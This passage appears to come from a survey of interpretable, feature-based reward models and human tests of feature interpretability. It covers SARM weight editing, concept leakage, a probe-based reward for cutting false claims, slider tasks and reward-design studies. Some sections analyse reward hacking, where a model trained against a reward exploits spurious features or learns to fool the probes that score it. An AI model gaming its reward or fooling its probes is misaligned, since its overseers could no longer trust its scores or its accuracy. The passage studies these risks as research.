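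The Skywork results for helpfulness fit the first explanation well. The largest effects came from the first two layers, on which all later layers depend, and the largest contributions came from the last three. But the last feed-forward block had the largest contribution, 5.60, and almost no effect. A backup cannot explain this, because no later block exists to compensate. A more likely cause is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It swaps outputs position by position until the shorter response ends, but the reward depends on the last position. If the preferred response was longer, the swap never reached that position.

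The exact correlations therefore deserve little trust. Each one also comes from a single pair of responses, and the ArmoRM figures use the average of its 19 heads rather than its real, gated reward. Even so, removing a feature that contributes a lot to the reward does not necessarily change the reward.

The same library tests named directions inside the model, such as "confidence" and "hedging", by adding them to the internal vector. In Skywork, adding one unit of confidence raised the reward by 0.77, and adding one unit of hedging raised it by 0.71. Since confidence and hedging are opposites, the two directions probably share something that neither name describes. For all six directions tested, the effect was about 2.9 times the cosine similarity between the direction and w. Adding the direction to the final vector would produce this pattern by arithmetic alone, so the test adds little information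 beyond the cosines.

Changing the text gave the opposite result. Skywork's reward fell when the testers replaced hedged wording with confident wording. It also fell when they replaced an honest correction with flattering agreement, even though "agreement" had been the direction that raised the reward most. Each comparison used only two pairs of texts, so either result could be wrong, but a user who had seen only one result would have been confident about the sign of the effect.

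### Editing the weight on a sparse feature

SARM, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built on SAE features, avoids the problem of later blocks by cutting the language model off halfway, at the layer that feeds the SAE's encoder. The features go straight into the weighted sum, so changing a weight has exactly the effect the formula gives. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM, so the design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

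To test whether a user could steer this reward, they picked the feature whose activity was most strongly associated with the better response in pairs about safety. They multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores rose clearly for the target set, the good responses to safety prompts, and stayed about the same for all others, including the bad responses to the same prompts.

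This is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose the feature because it was active on good responses to safety prompts, so raising its weight was bound to raise the scores of similar responses. The comparison group's average could also hide side effects. Suppose the edit adds 0.5 to the reward wherever the feature is active, which is in 60% of the target set, 20% of the bad responses to safety prompts, and nowhere else. The target set's average rises by 0.3. If bad responses to safety prompts make up a tenth of the comparison group, that group's average rises by only 0.01, even though a fifth of those bad responses gained the full 0.5. Separate results for the bad responses would have shown whether the edit raised their scores too.

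Some examples in the paper suggest that a feature may not move the reward as its name says. One text that activates the feature named "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites further questions, so a higher weight on that feature might reward polite endings as well as ethics. A sentence about reusable program code activates both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". The feature for derogatory and offensive content responds to a mild joke about sausages.

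#### Whether the features keep their meaning

Zhang and colleagues froze the SAE encoder and retrained all the layers below it on 80,000 preference pairs. Each feature still measures the same direction in the internal vector, but the layers that turn text into that vector have changed, so the feature may no longer mean what it did when the SAE learned it.

Suppose a response's value along the "ethics" direction is originally e, its amount of ethical content. If the feature has a positive weight and people also prefer correct answers, training can improve the reward model's predictions by changing the lower layers so that the value becomes e + 0.5c, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The "ethics" feature then also responds to correctness, so freezing the encoder does not prevent concept leakage.

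One of the paper's comparisons suggests that the lower layers can adapt a good deal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the model still scored 68.4, higher than ArmoRM. If the random layer was also frozen, the lower layers must have learned to express preferences through features that initially meant nothing.

GPT-4o wrote its descriptions after the retraining, from texts that activated the features in the finished model, so they at least describe the current features. But people usually hope that each feature means one thing because the SAE learned to rebuild the original vectors from a few features at a time, and the retrained model no longer produces those vectors. One could check the features directly by computing each one on the same texts before and after retraining, and discarding those whose values no longer agree.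 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

### What happens when a model trains against a feature

So far the responses have come from ordinary data. Training a language model to maximise the reward pushes it towards responses that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake.

A small calculation shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose a "helpfulness" feature equals a response's true quality, which has a standard deviation of 1, except that a certain phrase adds 6 points and occurs in 1% of responses. On ordinary responses the feature has a correlation of 0.86 with quality, which is high enough to satisfy most evaluators. Now generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score:

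| Responses to choose from | Chance that the winner has the phrase | Average true quality of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.1 |

Harder selection first improves the responses and then makes them worse, while the feature's own score keeps rising.

Splitting the reward into named attributes can help, because a response then has to do well on all of them. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model against several kinds of reward and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Quality rose steadily during reinforcement learning when they added scores from a separate model with attribute heads to those of a single-score model, but fell when they used two heads, one for quality and one for length. When they picked the best of up to 405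 responses, however, adding the separate attribute model gave worse results than the single score alone, because its heads were weak. Training both kinds of head on one shared network worked best in both settings. They measured overall quality and did not check whether individual heads, such as "correctness", still tracked the attributes they were named for at the end.

#### Rewarding a model for fixing its own errors

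Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) came closer to making that check in *Features as Rewards*. They wanted Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model, to make fewer false claims in long answers. Having a stronger model verify every claim with web searches is expensive, so they used probes, small networks that predict a property from a language model's internal activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels, so the probes are more like labelled heads than like SAE features.

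1. One probe finds the checkable claims in an answer, such as names and dates, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. In a separate conversation, the model is told about a suspect claim and must choose to maintain it, retract it or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections.
4. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

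The main safeguard is that, during training, the last two probes use the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations, which is the risk to the features in SARM.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer errors in the first place, 13 from fixing or retracting false claims, and 35 from inserting these changes into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

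Several checks suggest that the probes still tracked what they were supposed to:

- **Success by the original standard.** Gemini judged a growing share of the model's corrections and retractions to be successful as training went on. If the model had been fooling the probes, their scores would have risen without this improvement.
- **Accuracy on the trained model.** When the first two probes flagged a claim, they were right 85–88% of the time, though they found only 56–61% of the false claims.
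- **Old and new activations.** The last two probes were equally good at picking the best of 32 attempts whether they used the original model's activations or the trained model's.
- **No retreat into vagueness.** Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before.
- **Other abilities.** Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

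The first check is the most important, but it is weakened by Gemini having both labelled the training data and judged the results, with the same instructions. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes will have learned to accept it too, and the model could have learned to produce more such claims without any of these figures getting worse. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. They also say that longer training might make it easier for the model to fool the probes than to correct its errors.

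## How well people understand learned features when tested

Most of the judging in the tests described so far was automated. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked people to use learned features and computed DCI disentanglement and MIG scores for the same features. They knew of no earlier work that had compared such scores with people's understanding.

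### Rebuilding a target with sliders

In Ross and colleagues' main task, a participant sees two pictures, one of which is the target. Each learned feature has a slider, and a network redraws the other picture whenever a slider moves. The participant must match it to the target within a set tolerance, while a percentage shows how close the two pictures are. After 30 seconds without success, the participant may skip the question. Ross and colleagues expected people who knew what each slider did to finish more often and more efficiently.

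The study used two datasets with known factors. dSprites contains pictures of simple shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines contains graphs of a straight line plus a wave, which vary in slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, the study used three sets of five features. One set consisted of the true factors, one came from a VAE, and one came from a plain autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds data like a VAE but without the noise.

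Fifteen crowd workers per dataset tried all three sets in random order, with five targets per set. The researchers recorded how many targets the workers completed, how long they took, how far they moved the sliders and how much error built up. The workers also rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Dataset | Features | DCI | MIG | Targets completed | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
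| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.93 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.20 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.20 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.87 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.07 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.00 |

### What six points can show

Completion rises with both DCI and MIG on both datasets. Over the six rows, its correlation is 0.90 with DCI and 0.82 with MIG. Because there are only six points, the rough 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.35 to 0.99 for DCI and from 0.03 to 0.98 for MIG. Even these intervals assume the rows are independent, although the same 15 people produced three of them.

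The models also differed widely by design. Ross and colleagues wanted to validate their task, so they assumed that the true factors are easier to understand than an autoencoder's features and checked whether the task could distinguish them. Almost any reasonable score would rank these models correctly. DCI and MIG ranked them in the same order, so the study gives no reason to prefer either score. It also included no model with a DCI between 0.40 and 1.00, where many of the better learned features fall, such as those of the teapot VAE that scored 0.67.

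The size of a difference in score poorly predicts the size of the difference in performance. On dSprites, completion was 36 percentage points higher at a MIG of 0.09 than at 0.03, but only another 24 points higher at 1.00. Even with perfectly separated features, people failed a quarter of the dSprites targets.

### The same DCI with different difficulty

The two VAEs both have a DCI of 0.40, but participants rated the one on dSprites 6.20 for difficulty and the other 4.07. That gap is about four standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The difference between the datasets explains some of it, since participants also rated the autoencoder's features 1.06 points harder on dSprites, and the true factors 0.20 points harder.

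How well people understand learned features may also depend on which factors the features mix. In a small pilot, graduate students thought aloud while using the models. The student using the dSprites VAE found that two sliders each moved the shape diagonally, changing its horizontal and vertical position together. The student using the Sinelines VAE quickly found one slider for slope and another for height, and was still confused only by the properties of the wave. Ross and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the gap between the datasets, but their evidence comes from one person per dataset.

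DCI can't show this difference because it is an average. If all five features carry equal weight, a score of 0.40 can come from two perfectly clean features and three that mix everything evenly, or from five features that each score 0.40. In a reward, the two clean features would give the user two weights that are safe to edit, but editing any of the five moderately mixed features would have side effects. Reporting a score for each feature would distinguish the two cases.

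### Handwritten digits

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has no list of true factors, so DCI and MIG can't be computed for it. The slider task still works. Ross and colleagues gave five models to 15 people each, with seven targets per person:

| Features | Targets completed | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder | 38% | 5.60 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.87 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.67 |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.00 |
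| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.40 |

InfoGAN learns to generate images that another network can't distinguish from real ones, while keeping its features recoverable from the image. The β-TCVAE, which Chen and colleagues published alongside MIG, is a VAE with an extra penalty on dependence between features. The last model is a β-TCVAE that also received each image's digit in training and had a separate control for the digit.

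Completion was 11 points higher with the partly supervised model than with the ordinary β-TCVAE, but the standard error is about 9, so the difference could be chance. People also rated it easier to use, by three standard errors. Much of the benefit may come from the digit control, because one click sets the right digit and leaves only the style to adjust. All ten students in a think-aloud study mentioned being able to choose the number.

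Five of those students used the five-slider versions and could label the controls. Between them, they gave four labels for the autoencoder. For the partly supervised model, four called the digit control "number", "digit" or "class", and all five gave one slider a label related to rotation or skew. But they labelled another slider of the same model "up", "Widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus". A user could be somewhat confident that other people would understand a weight on rotation the same way, but not a weight on that slider.

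The completion rates probably understate the gap between good and bad models, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed all seven targets. With ten sliders, 42% of participants remained for the autoencoder and 88% for the partly supervised model, and they completed 35% and 71% of targets respectively. If everyone excluded had failed every target, the rates for all participants would be about 15% and 62%.

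#### Whether success requires understanding

People can also finish the task by moving each slider until the percentage stops improving. Several students did this when they couldn't work out what the sliders meant, and one found it less mentally demanding than trying to understand them. This would be easier with a model that can produce only a few kinds of picture.

Ross and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. The true factors of Sinelines can reproduce every graph exactly, and people still did best with them. People also improved most consistently over the session when they used the true factors or the partly supervised model, as expected if they were learning what the sliders meant.

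The robot's cup shows that the worry is still real in simpler cases. Suppose the display shows the mismatch √(Δa² + Δt²), where Δa and Δt are the remaining errors in distance and tilt. Rotation leaves this number unchanged, so it also equals √(Δz₁² + Δz₂²). A participant could move the slider for z₁ until the number stopped falling, do the same for z₂, and finish in one pass without knowing what either feature means. The rotated features would then score about as well on the slider task as distance and tilt.

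### Guessing the value of one feature

Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler task, modelled on existing tests. Participants saw a picture and guessed whether one hidden feature was low, medium or high. One version gave them eight example pictures for each level as a guide, and another showed them how several pictures changed as the feature increased. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

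With the example pictures, participants' accuracy on dSprites was roughly as expected, at 61% for the autoencoder, 76% for the VAE and 75% for the true factors. On Sinelines, the autoencoder instead scored highest, at 81%, compared with 67% for the VAE and 65% for the true factors. Participants also rated the autoencoder the easiest of the three. Neither result was statistically significant after the researchers' strict correction for 435 tests, but anyone who had used only this task on Sinelines would have picked the autoencoder, which had the most entangled features.

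There were two main causes. First, participants could match pictures by eye without working out what the feature meant, because the autoencoder's examples within each group ("low" or "high") were often so alike that matching was trivial. Second, some true factors are hard to read from still pictures. For example, rotations near 0° and 360° look alike but count as "low" and "high". Accuracy was near chance for rotation and phase but near perfect for shape, size and slope.

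The failure on rotation is only partly due to the test. A single weight on rotation would give very different rewards to almost identical pictures, which is a real problem for anyone who wants to weight that feature. The slider task largely hides this problem. Which features seem understandable can therefore depend on the test, and the right test depends on what people will do with the features.

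Different tests sometimes agree. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people predict a system's response, check a suggested response, and say whether a change to the input would make it wrong. In all three tasks, explanations that introduced new concepts hurt performance more than ones that repeated the same variables. These tasks all involve reasoning from an explanation, so they are more alike than moving sliders and matching pictures are.

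### Predicting which images activate a unit

The largest human tests concern single units of vision networks. In the usual test, a person sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then picks which of two new images activates it strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 answers about 767 units from nine networks. People were right about 80% of the time.

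Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, built a score to predict those results. For each new image, a program computes its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call this Δ₊ for the correct image and Δ₋ for the other. The score is the average over 20 questions of

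p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)),

where α is the only fitted number. The similarity measure comes from a network trained to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

Across units, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimate is possible given the noise in about 30 answers per unit. They then used the score to choose new units, the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in each of two networks, and tested 236 new participants on them. The correlation was 0.85. Choosing extremes tends to raise a correlation, but this is still unusually good evidence that the score predicts human accuracy, because the units were scored before anyone was tested on them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used an older similarity measure, which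 matched people's choices well only in a network's early layers.

The score predicts success at this particular test, which people can pass partly by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with images that carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50%, but it was 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the network ViT-B/32, because people could still rule out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. ResNet-50 had higher accuracy than ViT-B/32 in the original test (83% versus 80%), but a smaller gain over these baselines (23 points versus 26). The automatic score also uses the weakly activating examples, so it probably rewards elimination too.

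The test is also easy because the new images are the ones that activate the unit most and least in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel drew them from the 99th and 1st percentiles instead, accuracy fell sharply, and people did not necessarily understand the units they had understood well in the easy version. A reward weight applies to a feature at every strength, so the harder version is closer to what a user needs.

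Colin and colleagues used tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out wrong answers. Participants saw examples of an SAE feature and either clicked where it would be active in a new image or described it in their own words. Across six networks, results on the two tasks correlated above 0.8. Scores on both were higher for networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had looked for a similar relationship among individual units and found none. The two studies differ in their features, their tasks and whether they compare units or whole networks, so it isn't clear which difference explains the different results.

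### Predicting which texts activate a feature

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) provides the best comparison for language models. A person sees five short texts with some words marked. Four of the texts activate a feature, and the person has to find the one that does not. Over 56 features, people averaged 65%, compared with 20% for random guessing. They averaged 78% when the texts came from the strongest tenth of activations.

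| Automatic score | Correlation with human accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Language model finds the odd one out | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing (are the marked words the active ones?) | 0.69 |
| Detection (does the text activate the feature?) | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the texts according to a small embedding model | 0.48 |

A program predicts people's results well when it does the same task as they do, and less well as its task becomes more different from theirs. Fuzzing may predict their results better than detection because it also marks words. Both methods start from a written description, so they can give a low score to a feature that people recognise from examples but a language model describes badly. The human evidence is limited because Paulo and Belrose did the trials themselves, with 10 to 20 questions per feature.

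*C²R* (2026), a paper on a method for training SAEs, also checks the description-based test. It reports that three people and a language model gave the same answer 97.3% of the time on 30 features, and that the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares an automatic score with two researchers' ratings of how plausible 40 interpretations were. The score and the ratings agreed on whether an interpretation passed in more than 92% of cases. These results support using a language model in place of a human judge, but neither paper shows that features with high scores are easier to use.

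People can also agree with a feature's description even when the feature fails to activate on texts that fit it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) took features with description scores of at least 0.9 and had a language model write new texts to fit them. Human judges reviewed 62 of the new texts that failed to activate the feature. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from real activating texts, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. Such failures to activate barely lower the usual description score.

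A machine's performance isn't always a good substitute for a person's. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), three explanation methods could be clearly ranked by people's accuracy on partly masked images, but not by an emotion-recognition network's performance on the same images.

Human judgements also need checking. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time on whether an image contained a simple concept such as a lizard. When a concept is rare, this error rate produces far more false positives than true positives. Many earlier studies avoided this problem by showing people only the images that most strongly activated a unit, but this doesn't test whether other images that fit the description also activate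 it.

### Asking people whether they understand

People's own judgments of whether a feature makes sense can be a poor guide to how well they do when tested, though they would be much easier to collect. In the single-feature task on Sinelines, participants' accuracy ranged from 65% to 81% across the three models, but their average agreement that a feature made sense was between 3.73 and 3.77 out of 5 for all three. In Colin and colleagues' study, people were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the network with the lowest scores for locating features and for agreement between descriptions.

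The same thing happens when people predict a model's output from an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected more than 2,100 such predictions, some for new inputs and some for altered versions of inputs whose output people had already seen. According to a summary in *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), one explanation method helped people predict the outputs of models trained on tables of data, but people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how useful the explanations were. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations, participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 on average, then at 3.5 once they saw how well they had done.

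None of these tasks involves a reward. In the slider task, people can see the target and a percentage showing their progress, while someone specifying a reward may have only a rough idea of good behaviour. The tasks also don't test whether people can decide how much weight each feature should have relative to the others. A person could name distance and tilt correctly and rebuild every target without knowing whether the weights should be 2 and −1 or 2 and −2.

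## Whether people can specify the reward they intend

To specify a reward, a user has to name what matters, teach or choose a feature for each thing named, set the features' weights, and check the result. Researchers have mostly tested one or two of these steps at a time and done the others themselves.

### Naming what matters

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) had people explain to a chatbot how an agent should behave. Each person judged a few examples and gave reasons in one to three sentences. A language model then guessed which features the judgements depended on and suggested others to consider, and the person could revise the explanation. Finally, the chatbot asked about the examples it was least sure of. The reward model is a language model that uses these explanations to approve or disapprove of new behaviour,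 so nobody has to set weights.

In one study, nine people worked through scenarios from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car can't avoid an accident and must either stay on course or swerve. The researchers read the conversations and found nine features behind the decisions, including the number of deaths, the victims' ages and whether pedestrians were obeying the law. Participants drew on different subsets. For each pair of people, the researchers divided the number of features both used by the number that at least one of them used. The average was 0.464. (Two people who use five features each and have three in common would score 3/7, or 0.43.)

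People agreed even less about respect. Another 21 participants judged whether an agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards was behaving respectfully. Together they used 12 features. One person used a single feature, three used seven, and only one pair of participants used the same set. The average overlap was 0.357. A designer who listed sensible features in advance would have left something out for almost everybody.

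Even a complete list of features may not be enough to express the intended reward as a weighted sum. Some participants thought entering a neighbour's orchard was disrespectful unless the neighbour had intruded first. Suppose an unprovoked entry should score −1 and everything else 0. With one weight for "enters" and one for "neighbour intruded first", the first weight has to be −1, and the second has to be +1 to cancel it. But then the agent also earns 1 point whenever a neighbour intrudes and the agent stays at home. The user needs a third feature, "enters unprovoked", which is harder to think of than the other two.

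Participants' definitions also changed during the task. Many started with a simple rule about staying in one's own orchard and refined it after seeing awkward examples or reading the chatbot's suggestions. So asking people only once what matters would have produced an incomplete list.

The full dialogue gave more accurate reward models than the participants' first explanations alone. Accuracy was 65% against 53% for the Moral Machine and 68% against 59% for respect, with chance at 50% for both. Part of this gain may have arisen because participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue. If the chatbot had changed their minds, their first explanations were out of date. For the Moral Machine, small neural networks trained on 30 of a person's own decisions outperformed the dialogue, reaching 79%, though they received each scenario as a structured list of 26 numbers. For respect, similar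 networks reached only 59%.

### Teaching and choosing features

Someone who knows that a feature is missing still has to teach it to the robot. In the method of Bobu and colleagues, the user does this by recording feature traces, which are movements of the arm that make the feature's value steadily fall. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, tried this by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. They recorded ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, closeness to a laptop, and closeness to a person.

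The researchers had a formula for each intended feature, so they could measure the squared error of the learned version over 10,000 arm positions. The features participants taught had errors much closer to those of features taught by experts than to those of untrained networks. Participants who beat the average on all three features were also more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results. That is encouraging, given how poorly people's ratings matched their performance in the tests of understanding.

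Bobu and colleagues then compared the rewards built on these features with rewards that a neural network learned directly from demonstrations of the whole task. They measured each reward's error against the true reward.

| Situation | Features taught by experts | Features taught by the 12 participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot lacks one feature | Better than learning in one piece | Better than learning in one piece |
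| The robot starts with no features | Better than learning in one piece | No reliable difference |

The top right result is quite strong because the rival method had expert demonstrations on a real arm, while the participants had only a mouse and a simulator. The bottom right result suggests that errors that are tolerable in one feature become a problem when the reward combines several. Bobu and colleagues expect better results from people who can move the real arm by hand.

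Neither result shows that a user could specify a whole reward this way. The researchers told participants which features to teach, and experts supplied the corrections and demonstrations from which the robot learned the weights. Some features may also be too vague to teach by moving the robot's arm. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort.

If the features already exist, the user only has to indicate which of them matter. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask users for more than a choice between two options. In their main example, a person compares two mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. The person says which mushroom is better overall and on each feature, and describes the features that decided the choice.

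The method treats every feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms and assumes that the person would still prefer the same one. If the person mentions only colour and shape, and the mushrooms also differ in the other four features, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible swaps, so one answer yields 16 training examples, counting the original comparison.

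This works only if people mention everything that matters. Suppose the user who wants 2a − t for the robot's cup compares two videos. Video A has a distance of 1 and no tilt, for a reward of 2. Video B has a distance of 0.5 and a tilt of 3, for a reward of −2. The user picks A and says, "It stays farther from the laptop." The method then swaps the tilts and records that the user still prefers A. But A is now worth −1 and B is worth 1, so the robot learns from the opposite of the user's preference.

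Peng and colleagues tested the method on 36 crowd workers, in three groups of 12. Each person answered 30 questions. One group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared their features, and the third also described the important features. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. The second group took longer than the first and found the task harder. The study didn't find these differences for the third group, though with groups this small it could easily have missed a moderate one.

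The researchers gave these participants reward functions and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the participants were not expressing their own tastes. The study is good evidence that people can communicate weights they already know, but most users of a robot or a chatbot have never thought of their preferences as numbers.

### Setting the weights

Even specialists mostly set reward weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how researchers designed the rewards in eight publications on self-driving cars, based on the researchers' own explanations. All eight teams wrote a weighted sum of features, then adjusted the weights or features by hand until the trained car drove acceptably.

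Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts working in this way and found two kinds of mistake. First, the experts overfitted the reward to the learning algorithm they were using. Second, they judged how good each situation and action was on its own. An agent maximises its total reward over time, so a reward that ranks individual moments correctly can still lead to the wrong behaviour.

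In the test task, Hungry-Thirsty, an agent lives on a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to be hungry for as little time as possible, which means eating at every step. It can't eat while it is thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward has four weights, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Suppose food and water are in opposite corners, six moves apart, and a designer gives an agent 1 point for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty (since it can then eat), and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. These numbers look reasonable. An agent that never leaves the water is free of thirst for about ten steps in every eleven, so it earns about 0.73 per step. An agent that does what the designer wants walks six steps to the food, eats for about ten steps until it is thirsty, walks six steps back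 and drinks. That takes 23 steps and earns 6 × 0.8 + 10 = 14.8 points, or 0.64 per step, even if it never gets thirsty on the way to the food. The best strategy under this reward is therefore to stay by the water and never eat. Everyone understands hunger and thirst, so clearer features would not have prevented this mistake.

#### Showing the robot what matters

Users can avoid choosing numbers by demonstrating the task and letting a program infer the weights. The difficulty is that nobody can pay attention to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the probability of a demonstration τ as

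P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i over the demonstration, θᵢ is the weight the person wants, and βᵢ is the attention the person paid to that feature. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) and someone who cares but forgot about it (βᵢ = 0) therefore produce the same kind of data.

Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle them. To test whether this helps, the researchers had 12 people guide a real arm carrying a mug. Everyone knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. Participants gave new demonstrations under three conditions. The robot either gave no guidance, first performed the task as it had learned it so far, or named the feature it had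 learned incorrectly. The researchers chose that feature, so the robot always named the right one.

The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature. The researchers used the learned reward to select trajectories and scored these trajectories on a scale set by the range of true rewards. The score rose by 0.021 with the feature named, and fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. However, the program assumed only in the first case that people had concentrated on the named feature. When the researchers applied that assumption to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. When they dropped it, the score fell by 0.017 even with the feature named. The benefit seems to have come largely from knowing what people were focusing on, rather than from better demonstrations.

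Naming a feature did change how people gave demonstrations. When the robot asked about distance from the person, participants became less consistent about everything else. Their distances from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as without guidance, and the mug's tilt varied 1.9 times as much. Participants apparently took less care with the goals the robot hadn't mentioned. A program that assumed these demonstrations reflected all of their goals could conclude that the laptop hardly matters.

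They also disagreed about the feature the robot did name. When it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as they could. Compared with no guidance, the average distance barely changed, but the spread across participants roughly doubled. A positive weight on distance always makes farther better, so it can express only the second group's interpretation. The name "distance to the laptop" was accurate and everybody understood it, but it didn't tell them what information the robot needed.

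### Checking the result

Mistakes in the earlier steps would matter less if users could tell that a reward was wrong. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's choices with the reward's, provides one such check. Its full formula, a rank correlation called Kendall's τ-b, also allows for ties:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of agreements, and Q is the number of disagreements. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person.

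Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If a person compares only these three outcomes, the reward ranks all three pairs correctly and the coefficient is 1. If the comparison also includes a driver who makes the trip safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, that driver's average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the driver above a parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. Five of the six pairs now match, and the coefficient drops to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. To fix this, the designer would have to raise the penalty for a crash above 90. The coefficient can reveal such a fault only if someone includes a risky driver in the comparison.

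Doubling a reward doesn't change its coefficient, and neither does potential shaping if the behaviours being compared start from the same situations. The check also doesn't need many examples. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 well-chosen trajectories correlated highly with those based on 1,200.

Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of complete rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, many of them from the experts in Booth and colleagues' study. The participants could see an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and had to pick the reward that fitted it better. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than those trained on the other.

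| What participants saw | Successful choices | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two rewards | 65% | 661 seconds |
| The rewards and their coefficients | 93% | 334 seconds |
| The same, with a plot of the rankings | 95% | 393 seconds |

The 41% improvement that Muslimani and colleagues report is relative. The 65% is more worrying, since guessing would give 50%. More than half of these practitioners did no better than guessing when they had only the rewards to read, although three made no mistakes. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

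The high success rates are better evidence for the coefficient than for people's understanding, because participants could succeed by picking the reward with the higher number. The "expert" ranking was also based on time spent without hunger, the same measure later used to judge the agents, whereas a real expert's preferences would be less consistent.

Choosing between two finished rewards is also much easier than tuning one. In the later Lunar Lander study, practitioners set eight weights themselves. Those who saw the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload but still adjusted the weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained rewards directly, by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. In three simulated control tasks, these rewards did at least as well as ones trained in the usual way on the same preferences. If a program can set the weights this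 well, the user's main jobs are to supply good comparisons and notice when a feature is missing.

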